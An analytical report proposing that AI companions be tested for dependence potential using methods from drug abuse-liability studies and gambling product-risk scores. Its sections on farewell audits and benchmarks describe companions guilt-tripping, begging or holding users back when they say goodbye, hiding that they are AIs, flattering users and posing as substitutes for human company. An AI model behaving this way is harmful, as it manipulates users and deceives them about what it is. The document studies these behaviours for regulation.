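# Testing AI companions for dependence potential with methods from drug and gambling regulation

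## What drug abuse liability testing is and why it is proposed for AI companions

Abuse liability testing uses laboratory and clinical studies to estimate, before a drug goes on sale, how likely people are to take it for its psychological effects rather than for treatment. Drug makers run these studies on most new compounds that act on the brain. In recent years, several researchers and policy writers have argued that AI companions should also be tested before release, and some base this argument directly on how governments regulate drugs and medical devices. An AI companion here means a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT counts when someone uses it as a confidant.

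If a legislature prohibits AI companions from creating dependence, the regulator has to decide how to measure it. Hours of use are not enough to show dependence, because people also spend long hours on things they are glad to have. Distress when the service goes down is ambiguous too, because people also miss things that are good for them. Pharmacologists faced a similar problem about sixty years ago and developed several tests, each of which detects something the others don't.

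### Abuse, dependence and addiction

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance to drug makers, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), defines drug abuse as intentional, non-therapeutic use, "even once", to get a desired psychological or physiological effect. Abuse potential, or abuse liability, is the likelihood that such use will occur. The definition of abuse does not require harm or loss of control.

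Physical dependence is a separate state in which the body has adapted to repeated doses, and withdrawal symptoms appear when the person stops abruptly or cuts the dose sharply. Tolerance is also an adaptation, in which the same dose has less effect over time. The FDA defines psychological dependence as impaired control over use, which can come from the drug's rewarding effects or from the distress a person feels without it. The agency considers this close to what clinicians call addiction.

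A person can be physically dependent on a drug, and feel ill after stopping it, without being addicted to it. For example, long-term use of beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart disease, can produce physical dependence. Yet the FDA points out that people do not abuse these drugs and that the government does not list them as controlled substances.

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence of a behaviour makes that behaviour more frequent. If a companion's warm reply makes a user write more often, the reply is a reinforcer. Compulsive use is use that continues despite harm, or despite the user's own wish to cut down. A ban on reinforcement would cover many harmless things, such as good novels, so compulsive use is the better candidate for what a law against dependence is meant to prevent.

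The term "abuse" fits AI companions badly. A medicine has a therapeutic purpose, and misusing it means using it for something else. People use a companion for its psychological effect, so under the FDA's wording every contented user would be an abuser. A more workable term is "dependence potential", the likelihood that a product will lead users to rely on it in a way they find hard to stop. The beta-blocker example shows that this term also needs some care. In a May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, about 24% would miss it a lot and 40% would miss it a bit. These answers are some evidence of attachment, but they don't show whether anyone has lost control of their use.

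### From morphine to a general method

In 1966 the Committee on Problems of Drug Dependence, a body of the US National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council, produced *Testing for Dependence Liability in Animals and Man*, which it updated in 1972. Before 1966 nearly all published research had concerned morphine-like drugs, and the subjects were physically dependent monkeys or human addicts. One standard method was to give a new compound to a dependent animal and observe how it affected the animal's withdrawal symptoms.

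Testing for withdrawal made sense for opioids but was poorly suited to stimulants. People abused cocaine and amphetamines even though, as far as researchers in the 1970s could tell, stimulants caused no physical dependence in animals. (The FDA now recognises stimulant withdrawal, with signs such as low activity and sleep.) So laboratories put more weight on reinforcement. They fitted animals with a catheter in a vein and a pump that started when the animal pressed a lever, then compared the rate of pressing for a drug with the rate for salt water. Animals of several species worked for cocaine and amphetamines but not reliably for fenfluramine, and clinicians had also reported that fenfluramine's abuse potential differed from that of typical stimulants.

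The first researchers to try opioid self-administration made their monkeys dependent beforehand. In the same period, later researchers skipped that step and found that the animals still pressed for the drug, although dependence generally made them press harder. Drug-seeking therefore didn't require dependence, and beta-blockers show that the reverse is also true. By 1977 specialists were warning against relying on any single test, and they expected each test's weight to vary by drug class.

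The FDA's January 2017 guidance, which the agency still listed as final in June 2026, grew out of this work. Its recommendations are not binding, but a federal regulation requires a company to submit its abuse-related studies, with a proposal for legal control, if a new drug has potential for abuse.

### The battery, stage by stage

The FDA organises the testing as a series of decisions. If a drug or one of its main breakdown products acts in the brain, animal studies of behaviour come next. If a warning sign appears in those studies or in the early clinical trials, the company will probably need a dedicated human study. Most of this testing happens after the middle phase of clinical trials, because testers need to know the treatment dose first. Recreational users tend to take several times that dose, so many of the tests use doses up to two or three times the highest a doctor would prescribe.

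Chemists first determine the compound's structure and whether it can reach the brain, and they screen it against dozens of binding sites, including those for dopamine, opioids and cannabinoids. A match with a known drug of abuse is informative, but a compound without one isn't necessarily safe, since a novel mechanism may carry a new kind of risk.

Animal tests follow, usually in rats. In a self-administration test, the rat learns to press a bar for food, then for a known drug of abuse, and finally gets access to the new drug. If it presses much more for the new drug than for an inert solution, people will probably find the drug rewarding. In a drug discrimination test, the rat learns to press one bar after a dose of a known drug of abuse and another after a dose of the inert solution. Researchers then give it the new drug, and the bar it chooses shows which of the two the new drug feels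 like. The new drug counts as a full match if at least about 80% of the presses are on the drug bar.

During ordinary clinical trials, investigators check adverse events for signs of abuse potential, such as euphoria, hallucinations and feeling drunk. They have to interpret these in context, because elevated mood without clear euphoria is unlikely to count as such a sign in a patient taking an antidepressant. The same reasoning would apply to a lonely person who feels better after talking to an AI companion.

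Researchers test a drug's abuse potential in people with a dedicated human abuse potential (HAP) study, a blinded crossover trial in which experienced drug users rate the test drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse. They rarely run a separate trial for physical dependence. Instead, they usually assess it at the end of an efficacy trial by having patients stop the drug, preferably all at once, and following their symptoms for at least five half-lives (a half-life is the time it takes for the level of the drug in the body to fall by half).

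Once a drug is on sale, evidence of abuse comes from poison centres, treatment programmes, police laboratories, national surveys and internet forums where people describe their experiences. The FDA wants the number of reported cases compared with the number of prescriptions, and it does not accept this evidence as a substitute for testing before the drug is sold.

| Stage for a drug | What testers learn | Nearest counterpart for a companion |
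|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and receptor screening | Whether the compound resembles known drugs of abuse | Inspection of design and behaviour: displays of affection, reminders to return, appeals to stay |
| Animal tests | Whether the drug is rewarding enough to work for | No animal equivalent; volunteers work, wait or pay for access |
| Adverse events in trials | Whether patients report euphoria or similar effects | Reports of lost sleep, neglected duties or distress during a trial release |
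| Human abuse potential study | How much experienced users like the drug | Blinded ratings against a plain chatbot and a product already known to hold users |
| Monitored discontinuation | Whether withdrawal symptoms appear | A planned break from the companion, with daily diaries |
| Surveillance after sale | How much abuse occurs in practice | Usage logs, complaints and clinic reports, set against the number of users |

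Some of these pairings are closer than others. A planned break from a companion is much the same experiment as a planned break from a drug. The pairing in the first row is much looser, because pharmacologists have decades of evidence on which receptors matter and nobody has equivalent evidence for conversation. Dose is also hard to define, since a tester could measure minutes, messages or emotional intensity, and would have to decide what corresponds to three times the prescribed amount. A drug also keeps its composition after approval, whereas a provider can alter a companion overnight, so it is unclear how long any test result would stay valid.

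### How many people use AI for companionship

Published estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to 33%, and much of the spread comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. The highest figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, the most common rating of the relationship was medium, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends called theirs high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

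The numbers are much lower among American adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 of them for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 4% had ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share who used them for emotional support was much higher among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

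Three months later, Elon University classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That is far above Pew's 4% for companionship, but Elon counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used one to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up a little over 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's figure.

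In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around conversation with invented characters. The question covered use for any purpose, so it does not show where the emotional conversations took place. Still, a testing rule that covered only products sold as companions would probably miss many of these conversations.

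None of these surveys measured compulsive use. The closest item was in Elon's survey, which found that 20% of companion users had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way. That suggests worry, which is common among people with no disorder. Some psychologists doubt that "AI chatbot addiction" is a sound category yet, arguing that there is too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning in the people it would describe.

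### The comparison with addictive products

The phrase "addictive intelligence" comes from *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, an essay by Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024) published in MIT Technology Review that August. Both were then at the MIT Media Lab, where Mahari worked on law and computation and Pataranutaporn on how people interact with AI. Mahari later recalled, in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, that the essay grew out of a remark to Pataranutaporn that hardly anyone was discussing what AI might do to human relationships.

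The essay argues in three steps. First, people have to make the material for novels, television and social media, while a generative model can produce endless content to suit whoever is using it. Second, a companion tends to reflect the user's wishes back, which researchers call sycophancy. The user therefore gets affection without having to give any, and may in time lose the habit of dealing with people who have wishes of their own. Third, internet companies already design their products to hold attention, and the essay predicts that sellers of companions will do the same.

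This hypothesis is plausible, but the essay offers little direct evidence for it. Mahari and Pataranutaporn cite their analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs, in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, and experiments in which people who believed an AI had caring motives drew caring language out of it. The logs show demand and the experiments show a feedback loop, but neither shows users trying and failing to stop. The researchers say the risks are poorly understood and call for standard practices for testing models with diverse groups of people, including vulnerable ones. They consider static benchmarks inadequate because the addictive quality arises from the interaction between the system and its user. Drug testers move on from receptor screens to live subjects for a similar reason.

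Others have since taken up the comparison. MIT Technology Review's essay *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction* ranks companions above social media in their power to hook people. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) contrasts medical devices, which must pass rigorous testing, with information technology, which gets little oversight. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes pre-market approval and recall. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes the same gap, listing independent, verifiable safety testing among the things commercial chatbots lack.

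As of December 2026, no regulator, laboratory or standards body appears to have adopted an abuse liability protocol for companions, with a named comparator, a primary measure and a rule for interpreting the result. A Chinese draft framework came closer than most official texts. According to the law firm William Fry's *China's draft framework for emotionally interactive AI*, it would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to act where they find extreme emotion or addiction. This duty most resembles the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale, since the provider looks for dependence in people who already have the product.

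## Rating a companion's design and behaviour before anyone uses it

The cheapest way to test a product's dependence potential is to inspect it before anyone uses it. An inspector checks the product against a list of features that experts believe make products hard to stop using, then adds up a score. Drug makers do something similar when they screen a compound against known receptors. Gambling researchers have gone further and built scoring sheets for entire games. They call the features on these sheets structural characteristics, which are properties built into a game, such as its speed, that affect how people play it.

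In 2020 a House of Lords committee recommended that Britain's gambling regulator test every new game for addictiveness and other signs of harm, and refuse to approve any that scored too high (Delfabbro and Parke, *Challenges in the Measurement of Gambling Product Risk*, 2021). A regulator of AI companions could adopt nearly the same rule, provided that the scores are valid.

### How the gambling tools produce a score

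ASTERIG, the main tool in German-speaking countries, rates a game on ten dimensions. These closely match the ten in *Development of an assessment tool to evaluate the risk potential* (Meyer, Fiebig and colleagues, 2011), a study with the same two funders. Meyer's team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymous answers and then answer again. The 26 experts began with 61 characteristics from the literature and rated how strongly each would affect a vulnerable gambler. Merging and cutting reduced the list to 27, and another round reduced it to 14. The researchers added jackpots and advertising, which had mattered in a separate survey, and asked several hundred gamblers about the list. About half of these gamblers were pathological gamblers by the standard criteria. The researchers then dropped anonymity from the list because gamblers and experts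 disagreed about it.

To set the weights, the researchers asked experts and gamblers to rank 12 types of gambling by risk, then used a regression to estimate how well each characteristic predicted a game's rank. Of the ten characteristics they kept, event frequency, the time from one bet to the next, got the highest weight (3.0), and continuity, how long play can go on without a break, got the lowest (1.0). Because the weights come from these rankings, they reflect the respondents' beliefs about risk, which may not match how much harm each characteristic does.

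Meyer and colleagues checked the finished scores against harm, using data from a German national survey. The scores accounted for 84% of the variation between game types in the odds of problem gambling. That is high, but the team scored only 14 types of game, and slot machines and lotteries differ so much that almost any sensible list of criteria would separate them. Charity lotteries came out safest, and both funders have ties to them, though other surveys also find few problem gamblers among lottery players.

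ASTERIG scores each dimension from 0 to 10 and multiplies the score by a weight between 4 and 8, for a maximum total of 620. *Assessment Tool to Measure and Evaluate the Risk Potential of Gambling Products* (Blanco, Blaszczynski and colleagues, 2013) advises scoring individual products rather than whole groups, since one slot machine can differ a good deal from another. The table gives Delfabbro and Parke's scores for a fast slot machine, with a spin every two or three seconds and stakes of up to $10, and a weekly lottery, with $5 tickets and a $1 million prize.

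| ASTERIG dimension | Weight | Slot machine | Weekly lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequency | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| Continuity of playing | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| Availability | 7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Interval of payback | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of winning a profit | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Multiple games or stakes at once | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Variable stake | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Near wins | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Jackpot size | 5 | 30 | 50 |
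| Light and sound | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Total (maximum 620) | 62 | 522.5 | 212.5 |

ASTERIG divides its range into five equal bands, which place the slot machine at "very high risk" and the lottery at "low risk". That ordering is right, but the weights are harder to defend, because Meyer's study weighted nearly the same list of features differently. Continuity has the lowest weight in Meyer's study and shares the highest in ASTERIG, while light and sound rank fourth in Meyer's study and last in ASTERIG.

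### The case against the scores

Delfabbro and Parke find the gap between slot machines and lotteries reassuring, but point out that a layperson could have made the same distinction. The tool does worse on cases in between. A scratch card scores 330 points, near the top of the moderate band, although research generally finds that scratch cards cause few problems.

They accept only three of the ten dimensions as valid indicators of risk: event frequency, continuity and availability. For some of the others, it is unclear whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. A better chance of winning may keep people playing longer, but a worse chance means they lose their money sooner. The scales are also crude. A slot machine with a three-second spin is 60 times faster than a three-minute scratch card, yet it gets only 1.6 times as many points for speed, and any game with rounds shorter than five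 seconds gets the same maximum. Any game with both lights and sounds gets full marks for sensory design, however mild they are. The size of the stake is not scored, so raising it from 50 cents to $100 a spin would not change a machine's score.

ASTERIG also adds up features as if each worked alone. Its definition of event frequency already includes the pause before the next bet, which continuity also covers, so a fast game can get points twice for the same property. Meyer's team conceded in 2011 that the characteristics depend on one another and that some may have an effect only when another is present, which a sum of separate points cannot represent.

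Parke is not a neutral critic, since he helped to design a rival tool, GamGard, and both authors advise regulators and industry on product risk. But GamGard has similar weaknesses. *Gamgard Evaluation* (Frith, Beetham and colleagues, 2021), an independent review commissioned by New Zealand's Ministry of Health, combined a literature review, expert interviews and a scoring exercise at the national lottery company, Lotto NZ.

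GamGard also has ten risk factors, and its scores run from 0 to 100. Event frequency alone accounts for about 40% of the maximum. Makers can lower a game's score by adding spending limits, time limits, pop-up reminders or feedback on play. Because speed carries so much weight, they can also cut the score considerably just by slowing the full reveal of an online scratch ticket to 11 seconds. Lotto NZ treats any score over 60 as unacceptable. It also rejected a game that scored 52 because the game's ice cream symbols might appeal to children, a risk that no GamGard item covers.

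In the scoring exercise, two product managers and two researchers independently rated six games on 14 items. They agreed perfectly on ten items, mostly things a person can time or look up, such as the speed of the game, the largest prize and the accepted forms of payment. Agreement was worse than chance on "illusion of control", which is whether a game makes players feel that skill affects the result (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some raters had scored what the game offered, while others had scored what a player might believe. This matters for companions because most concerns about them involve what a user might believe.

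There is little evidence that GamGard scores track actual harm. An earlier evaluation at the University of Ottawa compared the scores with several sets of reports on which games cause problems. The correlations with reports from people with gambling problems varied widely, and none was statistically significant. In a Danish study of 4,932 players, however, those who played games that GamGard rates as high-risk were the most likely to be at-risk gamblers. Frith and colleagues concluded that GamGard was adequate as a preliminary screen within a wider programme, but they knew of no proof that the boundaries between its risk bands correspond to levels of harm.

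An interviewee from the GamGard business disagreed, and read both the Ottawa and the Danish studies as showing a good fit. The interviewee also answered the complaint that a feature's risk varies from game to game, saying that other items on the list capture this variation. GamGard leaves out light and sound because, in its owner's view, there is not yet enough research to score them. The company keeps details of the scoring confidential, partly to stop unscrupulous users from exploiting them. These answers are reasonable, except perhaps the last, because confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the weights.

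One academic the reviewers interviewed would drop feature lists and have regulators look at how much money and time players lose to a game, on average and at the extremes. The academic's reasoning is that these losses are the harm, and features are only ways of producing it. This argument is strong for games already on sale, but a new product has no players to measure, and a feature list is meant to let regulators assess it anyway.

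### A feature list for companions

No one has an equivalent of ASTERIG for companions, but one is easy to sketch. The table lists six design features with a possible scale for each, and scores an invented companion called Wren. Wren answers at once, remembers everything its user has told it and sends one good-morning message a day. It charges a flat subscription, keeps no count of consecutive days and lets people leave when they say goodbye.

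| Feature | Nearest gambling dimension | 0 points | 10 points | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply speed | Event frequency | Replies after several minutes | Replies within seconds | 10 |
| Unprompted messages | Availability | Never writes first | Writes first several times a day | 5 |
| Memory | None | Forgets each conversation | Recalls personal details for months | 10 |
| Paid intimacy | Variable stake | Nothing extra for sale | Sells affection or romance in repeated small payments | 0 |
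| Streaks | None | No count of days | A visible count that resets after one missed day | 0 |
| Resistance to goodbyes | Continuity of playing | Accepts a goodbye | Presses the user to stay | 0 |

With equal weights, Wren gets 25 points out of 60, or 42%, which is just inside "moderate" in ASTERIG's five bands. An inspector who thinks resistance to goodbyes is the main danger might triple its weight, and Wren would fall to 31%, or "low". Another, who believes that fast games are the riskiest and that a companion's hold on people comes from knowing them, might triple the weights of reply speed and memory. Wren would then reach 65%, or "high". No existing evidence settles which inspector is right.

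The scales are as doubtful as the weights. Nearly every chatbot replies within seconds, so almost every companion would get full marks for speed, and the item would barely distinguish between them. Giving Wren 5 points for a daily message relies on a guess that one message is about half as risky as several. It isn't even clear whether memory should raise or lower the risk score. A companion that remembers its user's plan to be asleep by eleven could help them stop chatting, but the same memory could also persuade them that nobody else understands them so well. The features probably interact too. For example, a streak is likely to have more effect if an evening message warns that it is about to end.

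A regulator could still use such a list without calculating a total score. Inspectors would know where to look, and a company would have to explain each listed feature it included. A total score would be useful only once someone had found out how each feature affects people. The case for including five of the six features rests mainly on analogy with gambling, games or social media, while there is better evidence for the sixth, resistance to goodbyes.

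### What companions do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did. A designer who wants to keep users in the conversation can use a goodbye as a signal that they are about to leave.

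The team then audited six popular companion apps, testing each 200 times. In each test, GPT-4o, a language model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of them independently sorted the replies into types of manipulation and agreed almost perfectly. Raters can therefore judge emotional pressure consistently if the categories are narrow enough, despite the disagreement over "illusion of control".

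The share of manipulative answers was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37%, the paper's main result. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion physically holding the user back. These answers came after four exchanges with a new user, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit does not show whether anyone designed them or the models learned them in training.

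To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
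|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The increase of up to 14 times in engagement reported in the paper's abstract is a count of messages, from a base of about a quarter of a message per person. The strongest tactic added a little over 80 seconds. The software also told participants when to say goodbye, so they had no real wish to leave. People who need to be somewhere else might behave differently, as might people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

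After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then tested statistically which of these ratings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity did when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger explained extra messages but not extra time, which fits people writing a sharp reply and leaving. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. The team also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Three-quarters of these people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

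A second experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the "one more thing" reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat, and it worked equally well after both. Expected enjoyment was about the same with the manipulative reply as with the neutral one (57 and 58 points out of 100 after the longer chat), while curiosity was clearly higher (68 against 52). People who were more curious also tended strongly to expect more enjoyment, so the two are harder to separate statistically than these averages suggest, but that correlation does not easily account for the difference in averages.

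This study is the best evidence that a feature on the companion list affects behaviour. It shows that a reply can keep people in a conversation without making them expect to enjoy it more, which is one reason to distrust time spent as a sign of satisfaction. It doesn't show compulsive use, because nobody checked whether participants came back after the session.

### Automated tests of model behaviour

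The farewell audit required hand-coding and sometimes a new account for every conversation. Automated benchmarks cover more behaviours at lower cost. A program sends a model a fixed set of messages, and a second language model judges the replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed benchmark for companion-like behaviour.

The benchmark is based on a design code written with the help of psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. The code's three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, should protect relationships between people, and should not prolong conversations for their own sake. Under these principles, the benchmark tests for nine specific faults, including claiming a personal life, expressing emotions, giving unsolicited flattery, offering itself as a substitute for human company, and using hooks to extend the conversation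 or bring the user back.

The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers filtered 1.4 million English opening messages for small talk in which ChatGPT had broken the code, which left 322. They added 647 more by having language models rewrite messages that had nearly qualified. Seven annotators could not tell the rewritten messages from real ones. To decide which faults each message could provoke, the researchers ran all 969 through three older models and kept every fault that appeared in any of their replies, which gave 3,147 checks.

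Results varied widely across the 26 models. Grok-3 failed 67% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, which appeared 19 months later, failed 14%, the lowest rate. The failure rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026, from 31% to 29%, and the rate for the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%. More capable models were not reliably better, and extra reasoning time did not help. The most common faults were that the model did not say it was an AI when a user seemed to think it was a person, and that it presented itself as a replacement for human company. Each occurred in 63% of the relevant checks, averaged over all the models.

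The test used messages that had already caused older models to fail, so a failure rate of 14% does not mean that 14% of ordinary replies break the code. The rates are useful for comparing models, and they seem reliable for that purpose, since using a different judge hardly changed the ranking. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra were released after the messages became public, so their makers could have trained on them, but these two models also had the lowest failure rates on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. Failure rates were generally higher in those conversations, which suggests that testing only first replies is too lenient.

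The benchmark covers few of the features on the companion list. Huang and colleagues leave out notifications and time limits because these belong to the product around the model, and a test of single replies cannot detect streaks or payments. Their code lets an informed adult override the defaults, for example by asking for role-play. Someone who picks a girlfriend character in a companion app has arguably overridden them, so the benchmark is least informative about the people who use companions most deliberately.

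Other 2026 benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) applies criteria for emotional dependence to ten models in adult and teenage settings. Some of the criteria cover behaviours close to the farewell tactics, such as expressing longing and asking the user to come back. Others cover behaviours with no counterpart in gambling, such as using pet names, undermining the user's other relationships and encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from parents.

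A different approach is to look for signs of trouble in what the user writes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports how well language models detect such signs in text about AI companionship. When a combination of three models flagged emotional distress after a conflict, it was right at least 83% of the time, but it caught only 44% to 67% of cases. There were apparently only nine such cases, so these figures are rough. A detector like this would miss many people in difficulty, and because it needs users, it is more suitable after release than before.

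Some benchmarks measure how good a companion is, and a developer could mistake a high score for evidence that the companion is safe. *CompanionBench* (2026) rates 28 models on ten capabilities drawn from psychological theory, using a simulated user that discloses more as the model earns its trust. Models built for role-play scored near the bottom because they offered warmth with little substance. The paper warns that a high score does not guarantee safety. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which rates models with measures from the psychology of attachment, also acknowledges that its metrics do not cover dependence in long-term use. A companion that earns deep trust would do well on such tests, but it might also be the hardest to give up.

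### From a score to a dependent user

A behavioural benchmark can predict how a model will answer messages like the ones in the test. A tester can rerun it quickly every time the provider changes the companion, whereas a trial with volunteers takes weeks. If the rate of clingy goodbyes rises from 5% to 40% after an update, a regulator has good reason to ask why.

For a rating to predict dependence, the behaviour has to keep people talking, the longer conversations have to bring them back on other days, and the habit has to become compulsive. The farewell experiments support only the first of these steps, and they suggest that some tactics may later drive people away. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app. Those who saw the companion grab the user's arm rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with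 46 for those who saw a neutral reply. A companion full of such behaviour would get a very bad score but might lose its users within a month. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, made them no more inclined to quit or complain than the neutral one, so a regulator who relied on complaints would probably miss it.

A good score doesn't prove that a companion is safe. Even if the companion is honest about being a machine, never flatters users and lets them leave without pressing them to stay, a lonely person may still talk to it for six hours a day because it is patient and always available. The person's circumstances are part of the cause, and inspecting the product can't reveal them.

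Gambling research offers a way to tie scores to harm. Frith and colleagues describe a Hungarian team that built a scoring tool from expert opinion, then re-estimated its weights using population survey data on gambling problems among people who preferred each type of game. The weights changed substantially. Researchers could do the same for companions with a survey that measured compulsive use and recorded which product each person used. This would only work for types of companion that people already use, and it would need enough products with different combinations of features to separate the effect of each feature.

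## Measuring liking against a placebo and a known comparator

Counting an AI companion's pet names and clingy goodbyes doesn't show how much anyone enjoys them. Chemical and animal tests of a drug don't show how much people like it either, so drug testers follow them with a human abuse potential (HAP) study. Participants rate how much they like the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse, because a score of 65 out of 100 would mean very little on its own.

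### How the study runs

The FDA wants participants who have recently taken drugs of the same general type for pleasure, because they recognise the effects and can tolerate them. The agency advises against using people new to these drugs, because nobody has validated their ratings as a way to predict abuse. Researchers exclude anyone who is dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, is in treatment or recovery, or has a serious psychiatric condition. Most participants are between 18 and 55.

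Volunteers then go through a qualification phase. They take the placebo once and the known drug once, usually without knowing which is which, and rate their liking of each on a visual analogue scale, a line on which 0 is strong disliking, 50 is neutral and 100 is strong liking. The known drug is the positive control, a comparator that should produce the effect if the test can detect it. To continue, a volunteer has to score the placebo between 40 and 60, and the positive control outside that range and at least 15 points from their placebo score. This removes people who like the placebo and people who get nothing from a drug that most users enjoy.

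The main study is a randomised, double-blind crossover. Every participant receives every treatment, in random order, and neither participants nor staff know which one is given on which day. Participants take the new drug at three or more strengths, the positive control at one or two, and a placebo. If one drug is a tablet and the other a capsule, participants swallow both each time, and at least one is a dummy. Researchers arrange the orders so that each treatment follows every other equally often. They leave a washout period between sessions, typically five half-lives of the drug that clears the body most slowly.

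After an oral dose, participants usually rate their liking every half hour for several hours, then less often for up to a day. The main measure is each person's peak score. This doesn't measure how the person felt later, so researchers also ask afterwards how much participants liked the drug overall and whether they would take it again. The FDA treats these answers as secondary measures.

### The three hypotheses

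Let μC, μT and μP stand for the mean peak liking of the positive control, the test drug and the placebo. The FDA asks for three tests:

1. μC − μP > δ1. Participants like the positive control clearly more than the placebo. If they don't, the study could not have detected a likeable drug, and its other results are worthless.
2. μC − μT > δ2. Participants like the test drug less than the positive control.
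3. μT − μP < δ3. Participants like the test drug about as little as the placebo.

The δs are margins that the researchers must fix and justify before the study starts. The second margin can be zero, but the third must be larger than zero because no finite trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal. Each test uses a one-sided 5% significance level, and the company must pass the second and third tests at every dose.

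When a trial tests whether a drug works, the statistician starts by assuming that it doesn't, and the company has to produce evidence against that assumption. A small or careless trial usually fails to do so, which hurts the company. If researchers tested abuse potential the same way, a small or careless trial would find no significant difference from placebo, and the company could present that as a favorable result. The FDA therefore reverses the starting assumption. The statistician assumes that people like the drug as much as a known drug of abuse and more than the placebo, and the company has to supply data strong enough to reject this, so noisy data count against the drug.

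### Esmethadone and solriamfetol

Esmethadone is a mirror-image form of the opioid methadone that lacks most of its opioid effects, and Relmada Therapeutics has been developing it as an antidepressant. In *The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017) has no meaningful abuse potential*, Shram, Henningfield and colleagues (2023) compared it with the opioid oxycodone in 47 recreational opioid users. They set the margins at 15, 0 and 11 points, taking the last from an analysis of eight earlier HAP studies. The planned treatment dose was 25 mg.

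| Treatment | Mean peak liking | Median difference from placebo | Middle half of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 52.7 | – | – |
| Esmethadone 25 mg | 54.2 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Esmethadone 75 mg | 58.7 | 0 | −1 to 8 |
| Esmethadone 150 mg | 64.9 | 7 | 0 to 23 |
| Oxycodone 40 mg | 83.2 | 35 | 18 to 49 |

Oxycodone scored far more than 15 points above placebo, so the study was valid. At every dose, esmethadone scored below oxycodone and, by the researchers' analysis, was equivalent to placebo.

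The result for the highest dose is less certain than it looks. The third hypothesis concerns means, and the mean for 150 mg was 12.2 points above placebo, which exceeds the margin. Because the differences were skewed, the researchers followed their analysis plan and used a sign test, which counts how many participants fall on each side of the margin but ignores how far they are from it. The dose passed this test with a median difference of 7 points (p = 0.036), even though a quarter of the participants liked it at least 23 points more than placebo. A regulator worried about abuse would want to know about that quarter. Still, 150 mg is six times the planned dose and the most that people can tolerate, and 25 mg produced almost no sign of liking.

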